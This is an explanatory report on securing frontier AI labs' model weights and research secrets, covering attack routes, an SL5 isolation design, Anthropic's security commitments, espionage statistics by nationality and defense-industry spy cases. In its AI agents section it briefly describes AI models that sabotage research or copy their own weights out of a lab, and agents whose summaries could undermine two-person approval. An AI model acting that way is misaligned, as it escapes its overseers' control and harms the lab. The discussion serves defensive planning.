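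Most of the 38 routes do not depend on an employee's loyalty. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, faulty settings and compromised suppliers. Five belong to a category called human intelligence, and three of those work through individual employees: bribery or willing cooperation, extortion, and placing a trained agent as a job candidate. In the other two, an investor gains leverage over the organization or its leaders agree to provide access. A nationality rule for employees therefore affects three of the 38 routes, and only when the employee is a foreign person. Extending the rule to visitors and suppliers' staff might add two more: direct physical access and vendors with access to information.

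Three of the 38 routes may account for more or less than 8 percent of the danger, because some routes are far more likely than others. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. But a thief needs only one route that works, and RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A lab whose staff are all loyal could still lose its weights through a badly configured server.

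### A design for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, from March 2026, therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO, among others, but their help does not commit the companies to following the standard.

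The design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds a network with no connection to any outside system. Inside that network are "weight enclaves," the only places where software may work directly with the protected weights. Researchers would have to submit code for testing instead of writing and running it interactively in an enclave, and the enclave would run only code with a valid cryptographic signature. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights would run elsewhere on the isolated network, under looser rules.

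Each enclave sits in a single facility, and hardware caps the amount of data that can leave it. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites, because the sites exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one type of training could work with drives carried between sites once a day, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible. They also leave open whether long-distance encrypted lines could withstand attacks by a leading state, and whether a company can vet its own staff well enough without government help.

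### What Anthropic promises, and whom it excludes

Several labs publish voluntary policies that tie security to a model's capabilities. In 2024, RAND found that these policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic has since published more detail in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. The security measures included limits on outbound data and two-person authorization, and were aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

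Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The standard also excluded state programs that specifically target the company.

An exclusion of this kind leaves every defense in place, and two-person authorization works on a foreign agent as it does on anyone else. But the company made no claim in its published standard that its defenses would hold against a state-compromised insider. That case matters most in comparing the two approaches, because such an insider is the thief whom nationality screening has the best chance of stopping.

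Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now sets out its security goals in the roadmap. As of October 2026, it promises protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones and hopes to remain highly protected against most attempts to steal weights, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers."

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. A companion project checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which helps detect tampering but does not prevent copying.

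### Broad access, spoken knowledge and thin evidence

A company cannot do without people who maintain the servers, run the security tools and approve the code that handles the weights. Edward Snowden held this kind of job when he administered systems for the U.S. National Security Agency. A company can divide these people's powers and reduce their number, which lets it examine each of them more closely.

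Technical controls also do little about what people say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to research secrets, most of them taken from the study of weights. They identified six as specific to research secrets, including drawing information out of staff in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Soundproof rooms and covered windows keep outsiders from listening or watching, but they do not stop an employee from talking. One listed measure, the "canary trap," can help trace a leak afterwards. The company gives different people slightly different false details, so the version that leaks points to its source.

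There is little evidence that the controls work in practice. Anthropic's roadmap reports that an automated system for attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, but it gives no comparable figures for attempts to steal the weights. The company redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid informing attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check how well the controls work.

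Government experience suggests that network isolation needs to be tested. Many classified networks have automated tests that look for unintended links to the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. A lab that isolates its weights but never tests the isolation would not learn about such lapses.

### AI agents

Software now has much of the access inside a lab. AI agents write code, run experiments and search internal documents, and they need credentials to do so. A nationality rule can restrict the person who instructs an agent or reads its output, but it cannot be used to screen the agent itself, which has no citizenship.

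An AI agent can leak secrets by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may answer a question with material from a compartment the user is not allowed to enter. The user could be a foreign person whom the company had deliberately kept away from those files. A lab can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only its user's permissions, though this makes the assistant less useful.

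Agents may also act against the lab, because of a flaw in their training or because an attacker has tampered with them. Thiergart and colleagues class such models as a distinct insider threat that might sabotage research or copy their own weights out. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although many of its defenses against states also apply. AI models would run experiments on confined machines with few privileges, outside the weight enclaves. An egress limit slows the copying of weights equally whether a person or a program started it.

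Two-person authorization is harder to adapt to AI agents. If an agent prepares a request and its supervisor approves it, only one human has made a decision. A lab therefore has to require that both approvals come from people, and that the two approvers do not rely on the same agent's summary of the request. Approvers could also face far more requests than they have time to read if AI systems automate the work of large research teams, which Anthropic thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027.

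## Statistics on prosecuted spies: how well citizenship predicts espionage

Nationality screening is worth doing only if foreign persons, or citizens of particular countries, steal noticeably more often than colleagues with the same access. Nobody has measured this at AI companies, so the evidence comes from espionage cases in government and other industries.

Four datasets cover most of this topic. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 American spies and was written for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covers 1,485 spies of any nationality. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) keeps a list of Chinese espionage incidents. *Racial Disparities in Economic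 Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), written with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, analyzes people charged under the 1996 law that made stealing trade secrets a federal crime.

| Dataset | Period | What it counts | Birthplace or citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig | 1947–2015 | 209 U.S. citizens | 76% native-born, 24% naturalized |
| Nowrasteh | 1990–2019 | 1,485 spies and arms smugglers on U.S. soil | 39% born in the U.S., 60% born abroad (12% in China) |
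| Nowrasteh, without arms-export cases | 1990–2019 | 670 spies | 44% born in the U.S., 56% born abroad (18% in China) |
| CSIS | Since 2000 | 224 incidents of Chinese espionage | 49% Chinese officials or soldiers, 41% private Chinese citizens, 10% others |
| Kim | 1996–2020 | 276 defendants | About 17% Chinese nationals; about three-quarters presumed U.S. citizens |

Someone who read only one of these lists could conclude that U.S. citizens commit all espionage, about three-quarters of it, or a tenth of it. The figures differ mostly because the lists include different people.

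### A list of citizens only

All 209 spies in Herbig's data are citizens because PERSEREC's database includes only citizens. For one 2008 case, the database lists three Americans but omits their courier, a Chinese national with a green card. Most of the 209 passed government secrets to a foreign state, and spies in a workplace that admits only citizens will mostly be citizens. The absence of foreign nationals from the data therefore doesn't show that excluding them from such workplaces reduced espionage, or that citizens are especially disloyal.

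Of the 67 American citizens in the data who began spying in 1990 or later, 23 (34 percent) were naturalized, up from 16 percent among those who began in the 1980s. Fewer than one in ten American citizens is naturalized, so naturalized citizens are heavily overrepresented. But the other 44 were born in the United States, and a rule requiring citizenship would have admitted all 67.

Herbig's data on motives bear on the argument that foreign governments can exploit loyalty and family ties. Divided loyalties were a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalized spies in the latest group and 13 of the 44 native-born ones. Coercion was much rarer, with seven cases among people who began before 1980 and only two in each later group. Herbig links the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain and the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which had once exposed people to blackmail. This is weak evidence about foreign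 nationals, though, because an engineer whose parents live in China may be easier to threaten than the citizens in the database.

About 60 percent of the spies in the latest group volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Of those who were recruited, 40 percent were recruited by family or friends.

### Rates by birthplace

To say that a group is riskier, one needs to know how many of its members didn't spy. Of the four studies, only Nowrasteh's includes an estimate of this number. It divides the number of spies from each country by the number of people from that country who lived in or visited the United States.

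More than half of the 1,485 people in the database broke arms-export law, many of them to supply Mexican drug cartels. Excluding these cases makes the figures more relevant to an AI lab. Without them, the yearly chance of being an identified spy was 1 in 25.8 million for people born in the United States, 1 in 5.3 million for people born abroad, and 1 in 614,000 for people born in China. Someone born in China was therefore about 42 times as likely to be an identified spy as someone born in the United States.

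This is the strongest statistical evidence for nationality screening. However, the figure compares whole populations, including children, retirees and people who never see anything worth stealing, so we can't infer from it that a Chinese engineer at a lab is 42 times as likely to steal as an American colleague. If, for illustration, people born in China were ten times as likely as native-born Americans to hold a job with access to valuable secrets, the ratio among people with such jobs would be about 4. The figure could also be too low, because Nowrasteh counts short-term visitors in the foreign-born population, which makes the rate for foreign-born residents look lower than it is.

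Birthplace also differs from citizenship. The database counts a naturalized American from Shanghai as Chinese-born, but export law treats that person like any other citizen. Nowrasteh found the information on spies' visas too inconsistent to analyze, so the study can't show how many of the Chinese-born spies a rule barring foreign persons would have kept out.

Finally, the database contains only spies whom the government found and chose to identify. Investigators identified 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Chinese espionage probably grew over that time, but so did the effort to find it. Nowrasteh notes that the government rarely prosecuted Israel's spies in the mid-1990s, although it believed there were many. He also notes that amateurs are easier to catch than trained officers.

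These problems less easily explain the finding that Americans of Chinese ancestry who were born in the United States made up about 0.9 percent of native-born spies and 1.1 percent of the U.S. population. The data include only five such spies, too few to establish an exact rate, but there is no sign that ancestry by itself predicts espionage. CSIS also holds that nationality, unlike ethnicity, is predictive, because many Chinese nationals plan to return home or have close relatives in China.

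### Spying for China and stealing for a competitor

The CSIS list can't be used to test that claim about nationality, because it includes only espionage on behalf of China. A list of French espionage would presumably contain many French citizens. The list also counts incidents, each of which may involve one engineer or an entire hacking campaign. About 46 percent of the incidents involved hacking, usually by groups tied to the Chinese state, and hiring rules would not stop an intruder in China. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 incidents and attributed 45 percent to Chinese officials or soldiers and 30 percent to private Chinese citizens. The later edition puts those shares at 49 and 41 percent, so they evidently depend on which incidents the survey includes and how it sorts them.

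Incident counts are also a poor measure of damage. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging means of Chinese economic espionage, even though hacking accounts for much of the public record.

Kim's data are closer to what a private company faces, since the Economic Espionage Act covers theft from businesses whether or not a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors alleged that 46 percent of the 276 defendants stole for a person or organization in China, and that another 42 percent stole for an American one. The second group includes employees who took files to a domestic rival.

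Court records seldom give race or citizenship. Kim inferred ethnicity from names and assumed defendants were citizens unless an indictment or press release said otherwise. By this method, about 46 of the 104 defendants with Chinese names (44 percent) were Chinese nationals, and at most about a quarter of all defendants were foreign nationals. The true share could be higher, because the method counts green-card holders as citizens if neither document mentions their status.

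The newest count adds little information about citizenship. According to The Bradford Era's *House report* (2025), a congressional report in February 2025 listed more than 60 cases linked to the Chinese Communist Party in 20 states. That total includes both espionage and the intimidation of critics abroad. The newspaper's headline also gives 224 espionage incidents "in three years," but that period is probably wrong, because CSIS gives the same number for all the years since 2000.

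A lab would need to know the rates of theft among foreign nationals and citizens doing the same work with the same access, but none of the four datasets gives them. Together, the datasets support only the weaker conclusion that being a Chinese national probably raises the chance that someone will steal for China, by an unknown factor, and that a large share of thieves are citizens.

### Bias in who gets prosecuted

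A dataset of prosecutions also reflects prosecutors' decisions. Kim looked for signs of bias in how the cases ended. Among defendants with Asian names, 26 percent were never convicted of anything more than a false statement or a similar offense arising from the investigation, compared with 11 percent of defendants with Western names. The share was highest, at about one in three, among defendants of Asian descent whom Kim coded as U.S. citizens.

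Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) had already found this difference in a smaller sample of 187 defendants, at 22 percent compared with 11 percent. Kim calls the defendants counted in these percentages possibly innocent, but some may have been guilty, since prosecutors also drop charges when a court excludes key evidence.

Defenders of the Justice Department reply that China tries to recruit people of Chinese descent, so more of them become spies. That could explain why prosecutors charge more of them, but not why a larger share of those charges fail. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence before charging anyone, a group with more spies would have more convictions, but its failure rate needn't be higher.

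*Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) formally tests this logic on 253 cases with 419 defendants, including companies. Charges against defendants with Chinese names more often ended in dismissal or acquittal, although the indictments were harsher on average. The same pattern appeared among arguably marginal cases alone. This check matters because a group with many airtight cases and many hopeless ones may have the same average failure rate as a group in which every case is middling. The paper also finds that when prosecutors announced a theft from a publicly traded company, investors reacted less if the defendant was of Chinese descent, perhaps because they doubted the charges or thought less was at stake.

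Some explanations don't involve prejudice. Kim suggested in 2018 that prosecutors might file early, on weak evidence, because they fear that a suspect with ties abroad will flee. The 2021 data give this fear limited support. Of 249 defendants released on bail, one fled, and that person was one of 26 Chinese citizens released. But judges had decided that these defendants were safe to release, and often took their passports. Another 17 defendants, most of them Chinese nationals, were beyond the reach of U.S. courts when prosecutors charged them. A second explanation is that evidence about a foreign buyer may be harder to obtain than evidence about a local competitor.

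In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon rejects Kim's method as flawed and concludes that nationality, rather than ethnicity, is the key variable in technology theft linked to China. Inferring ethnicity from names is crude, but the highest rate of unproven charges was among people Kim took to be citizens, and a pattern based purely on nationality would not produce that.

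Removing unproven cases changes the overall picture only slightly. People with Chinese names make up 43 percent of Kim's Chinese- and Western-named defendants, and removing unproven cases at the rates Kim reports would lower that share to about 39 percent. Selective investigation could distort the statistics far more. If the FBI examines every Chinese engineer who downloads files before leaving a job and ignores other engineers who do the same, the resulting convictions may all be sound, but the statistics will greatly exaggerate the difference between the groups. Lewis (2021), in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’*, stresses how much about the threat remains unknown. Enforcement has at times focused on places with little to steal. Only 3 percent of Kim's cases involved academic or government research institutions, and Rowe found that none of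 the professors arrested in a wave of university cases was charged with economic espionage.

### An invented laboratory

Even a reliable difference between groups doesn't settle whether to exclude one of them, because nearly everyone in every group is innocent. The following example illustrates this with invented figures. Its spy rates are far higher than any in Nowrasteh's data, partly because a leading lab is an unusually attractive target.

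A lab employs 3,000 U.S. citizens, 600 Chinese nationals and 1,400 other foreign nationals. One in 2,000 citizens is a spy, as are one in 200 Chinese nationals and one in 1,000 of the others. The expected numbers of spies are:

- citizens: 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5
- Chinese nationals: 600 ÷ 200 = 3.0
- other foreign nationals: 1,400 ÷ 1,000 = 1.4

The expected number of spies in the lab is 5.9. Barring Chinese nationals would reduce that number by 3.0, about half, and exclude 597 innocent people. A Chinese national in this lab is ten times as likely to be a spy as a citizen is, but 99.5 percent of the Chinese nationals are innocent. Barring every foreign national would leave 1.5 expected spies and exclude nearly 2,000 innocent people.

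Suppose the lab bars nobody but gives only 50 of its 5,000 employees, chosen at random, access to the weights. The expected number of spies with access falls from 5.9 to 0.059. The nationalities of the 50 matter much less than their number. If all 50 were Chinese nationals, the expected number of spies among them would be 0.25, still far below the 2.9 expected to remain in the lab after a bar on Chinese nationals.

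One successful spy is enough to steal the weights, so the chance that at least one spy has access may matter more than the expected number of spies. If each person's chance of being a spy is independent, that probability is 99.7 percent with no restrictions, 94.5 percent after barring Chinese nationals, and about 6 percent with access limited to 50 people. Halving the number of spies does little good when several remain. The ban looks better if spies are rare. If every rate were a hundred times lower, it would cut the probability from about 6 percent to about 3 percent, but it would exclude almost 600 innocent people to remove an expected 0.03 spies.

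The least certain number is the rate among Chinese nationals. The table varies it and keeps the other two rates fixed.

| Spies among Chinese nationals | Expected spies at the lab | After barring Chinese nationals | Share removed | Expected spies with access if 50 random staff have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (same as citizens) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 9% | 0.032 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 17% | 0.035 |
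| 1 in 200 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% | 0.059 |
| 1 in 50 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 81% | 0.149 |

The bar removes between 9 and 81 percent of spies, depending on the row, and no existing dataset shows which row is closest to the truth. The access limit removes 99 percent in every row because it doesn't depend on the rates. That figure holds only if the technical controls work, because a spy outside the group of 50 who can break into the weights server from an office laptop still has access.

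A lab could also combine nationality screening with a 50-person limit on access to the weights. If it chose those 50 people at random from staff who aren't Chinese nationals, the expected number of spies with access would fall from 0.059 to 0.033, and the chance of having at least one would fall from about 6 percent to about 3 percent. Nationality screening would add more protection for a research secret that many people need to know. Suppose 500 people must understand a training method. The chance that at least one is a spy is about 45 percent if the lab chooses them from all staff, and 28 percent if it excludes Chinese nationals. Nationality screening is therefore most useful for the assets that technical controls protect least, provided that the difference in rates is real and the adversary doesn't respond to the screening.

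### If the adversary adapts

If a lab bars Chinese nationals, an intelligence service can recruit other people. If the service replaced all the spies it lost in the example, the lab would again have 5.9 spies and would have excluded 597 innocent people with no benefit. If it replaced half of them, the lab would have 4.4 spies, so the bar would have reduced the number of spies by a quarter instead of half.

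China already recruits people born elsewhere. Of the 276 people in Nowrasteh's database who spied for China, 171 were born there and 65 were born in the United States. Excluding arms-export cases, people born in China made up 72 percent of those who stole from private organizations for China, but only 50 percent of those who stole from the U.S. government. One would expect this difference if China turned to other recruits when citizenship rules kept its own nationals away from government secrets. But the difference doesn't prove that, because the Chinese-born group includes naturalized citizens and the figures don't show how many people would have stolen government secrets for China without the rules.

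Recruiting a citizen with no relatives or career prospects in China is probably harder, since such a person may be more difficult to approach and more likely to report the approach. But recruitment can still be cheap. Herbig describes how Tai-Shen Kuo, a naturalized American working for a Chinese handler, paid for a Pentagon weapons analyst's meals and gambling trips and let him believe that his information would go to Taiwan. Vetting for ties to China would have revealed little of concern about an analyst who thought he was helping Taiwan.

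Someone barred from sensitive work can also spy through a colleague who has access. Of the 62 spies in Herbig's study who had no security clearance when they began, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. A barred engineer who still works on other projects at the lab could do the same.

The benefit of the access limit also depends on the adversary not targeting the 50 people who can reach the weights. A capable service would try to learn their names and concentrate on them. Targeting would have to make one in 17 of them a spy, about 50 times the lab's average, to bring the expected number of spies among the 50 up to the 2.9 that the bar leaves in the whole lab. That is a large increase, but an adversary needs only one spy with access. If it could reliably recruit one of the 50, the expected number of 0.059 would no longer apply, and the lab would be relying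 on two-person authorization and egress limits to stop that person.

A small group is at least easier to defend. With the same budget, the lab could spend a hundred times as much on vetting and protecting each of the 50 as on each of its 5,000 employees. The extra vetting would also cover citizens, whom the adversary would have more reason to recruit if the lab barred everyone else.

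## Espionage cases in the defense industry

U.S. defense contractors already combine nationality screening with access controls. ITAR and clearance rules keep most foreign nationals away from sensitive work, and the firms add guards, passwords and locked rooms. Four of the five spies in the table got past these measures as insiders. The fifth, Xu Yanjun, tried to get secrets out of GE Aviation without working there.

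| Spy and company | Citizenship | Clearance | Period of spying | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi Mak, Power Paragon | U.S., naturalized 1985 | Yes | Disputed; ended 2005 | 24 years, 5 months |
| Dongfan "Greg" Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | U.S., naturalized 1972 | Secret, 1973–2002 | About 1979–2006 | 15 years, 8 months |
| Noshir Gowadia, formerly Northrop | U.S., naturalized | Top Secret at Northrop; clearance ended 1997 | 2002–2005 | 32 years |
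| Christopher Boyce, TRW | U.S., native-born | Top Secret | 1975–1976 | 40 years |
| Xu Yanjun, targeting GE Aviation | Chinese | None | 2017–2018 | 20 years |

All four insiders had met a citizenship requirement and passed a background investigation. Xu would not have met the citizenship requirement, but he never applied for a job, so he was never screened.

### Chi Mak

Mak was born in China and moved to the United States from Hong Kong in the late 1970s. He became a citizen in June 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy case patterns the Chinese style of espionage*. Three years later he joined Power Paragon, a California company that makes electrical systems for Navy ships.

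China Watch Canada's *How the F.B.I. Cracked a Chinese Spy Ring* (2014), a repost of a New Yorker article, describes how the FBI caught Chi Mak. After a tip in 2004, agents recorded his calls, followed him and secretly searched his house, where they found stacks of documents about Navy technology. They also searched his trash every week, but found nothing for months. In February 2005, an agent found torn scraps of paper that fitted together into two lists, one of naval technologies and the other of instructions for collecting information at conferences.

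The *Second Superseding Indictment*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, alleges that Mak and his wife copied files onto three discs on October 23, 2005, and that his nephew encrypted them two days later. On October 28, Mak's brother Tai and Tai's wife took the encrypted disc in a suitcase to the Los Angeles airport, where officers found it and arrested them.

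How much harm Mak did is uncertain. Smith (2012), in *United States v. Mak*, describes the two documents behind the export charges, one about a quieter electric drive for submarines and warships and the other about a power switch for ships. Neither was classified. The Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese 'spy' case goes to the jury* reports that Power Paragon engineers had already presented both at conferences, though without the company's permission, and that prosecutors called no witness who said Mak had given information to China. The jury still convicted him, after the judge told it that the government had to prove the information was not in the public domain.

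Mak's motive and the length of his spying are also disputed. Prosecutors called him a trained agent who had worked for Chinese intelligence since his years in Hong Kong. An investigator testified that Mak had confessed to sending information to China since the early 1980s, but nobody recorded the interview and Mak denied confessing.

Vetting failed partly because it relied on Mak's own answers. At sentencing, the judge said that Mak had lied on his immigration and clearance forms, according to 6abc's *Engineer gets 24.5 years in prison*. Power Paragon's document handling also looks weak, since prosecutors said Mak had copied classified papers from the company's safe and kept them in his cubicle. The airport search succeeded only because agents already knew about the trip.

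Mak would have passed a citizenship requirement, and his courier, Tai, would have qualified for access under export law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Acting as Foreign Agents* (2005) identifies Tai as a green-card holder, which made him a U.S. person under ITAR. Mak could therefore have shown him the files in California without an export license, and the crime was trying to take them to China.

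### Dongfan Chung

The FBI found Chung through Mak, whose address books contained Chung's name. Agents then searched Chung's trash and found over 1,000 pages of Boeing paperwork that he had hidden in Chinese newspapers. In September 2006 they searched his house and found about 300,000 pages on the Space Shuttle, the Delta IV rocket and several military aircraft. Most were in binders in a storage area under the house.

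Chung spied out of devotion to China, which he called his "motherland" in letters. In *United States v. Chung*, the trial judge, Carney (2009), mentions medals and pins from Chinese aviation organizations as Chung's reward. Chung was born in China, began working at Boeing in 1964, became a U.S. citizen in 1972 and received a secret clearance the next year.

His clearance required him to disclose foreign travel and contacts with foreign officials. In 1985 he gave technical briefings in China and came home with more than 45 questions from an aircraft factory. He later arranged for a Chinese consul in San Francisco to deliver 27 design manuals. He hosted Gu Weihao, an official of China's aviation ministry, on several visits in the early 1990s, and he dined with Chinese consuls for more than a decade. In a 1987 letter, Gu suggested cover stories for a trip, such as visiting relatives.

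Chung's case is the clearest example here of foreign contacts that individual vetting might have caught but that could not be inferred from citizenship. An investigator would have had nearly 30 years to compare his travel and social life with his disclosures and notice a discrepancy.

Boeing's technical controls were considerable for their time. Armed guards checked identification, managers approved access to sensitive documents, and the company reserved the right to search bags and cars. The shuttle database required a password and a need to know. But Chung's job gave him that need, and the controls did little to limit how much he took. In 2002 he learned that Boeing would lay him off. Of the 600 dated database documents in his house, 514 had been printed between that news and his trip to China in September. An alert for bulk printing by departing employees might have stopped him.

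Boeing then brought Chung back as a contractor in 2003 to help investigate the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), he downloaded more files from the same database that autumn, a year after his clearance had ended. The files were export-controlled, but U.S. citizens need no license to see them.

At sentencing, the judge said that nobody knows how much of this reached China, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese spy gets more than 15 years in prison*. The six economic espionage convictions rested on trade secrets that Chung possessed and intended to use for China's benefit. Two of the documents described a launch-pad system for the Delta IV that had taken Boeing five years and almost $50 million to develop.

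### Noshir Gowadia

Gowadia, an engineer born in India, worked at Northrop from 1968 to 1986 and helped design the exhaust system that hides the B-2 stealth bomber from heat-seeking sensors. He did other classified work as a contractor until 1997, when the government ended his clearance.

Gowadia's spying began years later. According to *United States v. Gowadia* (McKeown, 2014), he wrote to a Swiss defense official in October 2002 about his success with the B-2 and offered to do the same for Swiss helicopters. He made similar approaches to people at defense contractors in Germany and Israel. Between 2003 and 2005, he traveled to China six times to design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect.

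Prosecutors said Noshir Gowadia needed money for a $15,000-a-month mortgage on a house in Maui, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011). The amount he earned is unclear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information* says China had paid him at least $110,000. In *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*, Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force's investigative service, puts the total at about $2 million, including payments for secrets about the B-2.

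Kidwell writes that Gowadia came under suspicion because he marketed his consulting services aggressively. When agents searched his house in 2005, they found classified documents, including one from which he had cut the word "secret."

Better checks on what he took home might have recovered those papers, but no access control could have removed what he remembered. He wrote to the Swiss official 16 years after leaving Northrop. A rule aimed at Chinese nationals would not have affected him, since he was an Indian-born American who offered his services to several countries. Financial vetting might have flagged him, because he paid no income tax from at least 1997 until his arrest. But once his clearance ended, the government had no reason to keep vetting him.

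### Christopher Boyce

Christopher Boyce, the son of a former FBI agent, was born in California. TRW, a contractor that built spy satellites for the CIA, hired him as a clerk in 1974, when he was 21. He soon had a Top Secret clearance and worked in a vault that handled coded messages about the satellites. From 1975 he copied secrets there, and his childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. Boyce took a share of the money but said he acted out of disillusionment with the U.S. government.

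Boyce was caught largely by luck. In January 1977, Mexican police arrested Lee outside the embassy for reasons unrelated to espionage and found film of secret documents on him. The FBI arrested Boyce ten days later.

TRW gave Boyce, a junior employee, access to some of its most valuable secrets without reliably preventing him from bringing in a camera or carrying documents out. Two-person authorization and bag searches would have made both harder. Vetting could also have revealed his ties to his accomplice Lee, a convicted drug dealer. A citizenship rule would not have stopped Boyce, because he was a US citizen.

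The Department of Defense's *Report of the DOD Industrial Security Review Committee* has one appendix on the Boyce case and another on William Bell, an American engineer at Hughes Aircraft who sold radar and missile secrets to Polish intelligence. Bell had money problems and a Polish neighbor who turned out to be an intelligence officer, and vetting is supposed to examine both debts and foreign contacts.

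These warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. An investigator who rejected every applicant with debts, relatives abroad or a friend with a criminal record would exclude many honest engineers. At a Senate hearing reproduced in Vote Smart's *At Intelligence Hearing, Harris Highlights Risks of Interim Security Clearances*, a Defense Department official said that 486 people from industry had been refused a full clearance in the previous year, including 165 who had already received interim clearances. There is no way to know how many of the 486 would have become spies.

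### GE Aviation and the FBI

Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted GE Aviation's designs for composite jet-engine fan blades and casings. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited a Chinese-born GE engineer to give a talk and paid for the trip. Xu met him there under a false name, posing as a member of a scientific association.

The FBI learned of the visit and approached GE that autumn. The engineer agreed to cooperate and kept writing to Xu under the FBI's direction. When Xu asked for technical information, GE supplied material that it could safely give away. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and arranged to meet him in Europe, hoping to copy the files. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange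 in 2024.

The investigation worked because GE and the FBI each had information the other lacked. The FBI knew about the contact in China, which would not have appeared in GE's access logs, while GE knew which files mattered and which it could safely release. GE also left the engineer in place long enough for the FBI to identify Xu as the person behind the requests. Firing the engineer immediately would have ended his contact with Xu, but Xu could have approached another employee.

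It also depended on the engineer's help, which benefited GE more than excluding him would have. If a company treats every Chinese-born employee as a suspect, fewer of them may report a strange invitation or agree to help the FBI. The case doesn't prove this, since the engineer cooperated only after agents had confronted him.

None of the five investigations is known to have started with an employer's access logs. In Mak's case, the source of the tip is uncertain. The New York Sun's *FBI Frets in Spy Case Over China* notes that nobody discussed the tip at his trial, and that a Washington Times reporter had attributed it to someone inside China's security apparatus. A company cannot count on such tips, but it can improve its own monitoring and make it easy for staff to report approaches from outside.

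### The spies who were never hired

These cases are weak evidence against nationality screening. Every insider had passed it, but screening had left almost no one except citizens to catch. The same is true of Herbig's list of American spies. At Raytheon, 68 percent of about 64,000 employees held a clearance, according to Senate testimony by Chappell (2018). That is about 43,500 people, almost all of whom had to be citizens.

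Suppose a contractor has four spies who are citizens, and consider two possibilities. In the first, its citizenship rule has kept out six foreign nationals who would also have spied. In the second, it has kept out none. The court records look the same either way, with four citizens and no foreigners. In the terms of probability theory, the records are equally likely under both hypotheses:

P(four citizen spies | the rule stopped six) = P(four citizen spies | the rule stopped none)

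By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses should not change anyone's opinion about which is true. Someone who already thought that screening prevents a great deal of espionage therefore has no reason to change their mind after reading the files.

Studies of spies can make the problem worse by leaving people out. Taylor and Snow (2010) studied Americans who betrayed their country. They excluded undetected spies, as well as foreign agents who had tried to penetrate national security organizations, unless those agents had become citizens and been caught. These exclusions make sense in a study of American traitors, but they remove some of the people a citizenship rule is meant to stop.

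Even when screening doesn't stop a hostile intelligence service, it can slow it down. Mak had lived in the United States for about a decade when he started at Power Paragon, so if prosecutors were right that China planted him, it waited years for that access. Without citizenship rules, a service might have placed an agent in a similar job within months. Screening can also force a service to use riskier methods. Xu had to approach an engineer from outside, persuade him to travel and then travel himself, and each step gave the FBI a chance to catch him. A colleague of Xu's working inside GE could have copied the files without taking those steps.

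Mak and Chung were both born in China and, according to the courts, worked for it. They kept their ties to China through decades of American citizenship. A Chinese national who arrived last year and plans to return may have stronger ties, or at least more relatives whom the government can threaten. On this view, the two cases show that citizenship is too weak a filter, and a company should examine foreign ties more strictly rather than stop screening.

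The first part of this reply is correct, so these cases do not show that screening is useless. The rest is plausible but unproven. The delay in Mak's case counts as a benefit only if he was a planted agent, which he denied. Whatever GE's hiring rules were, Xu's service might have preferred to recruit GE employees from outside, since it then did not have to place its own people. The argument from foreign ties supports examining individuals at least as much as it supports excluding a nationality, because thousands of other Chinese-born Americans had no contacts like Chung's.

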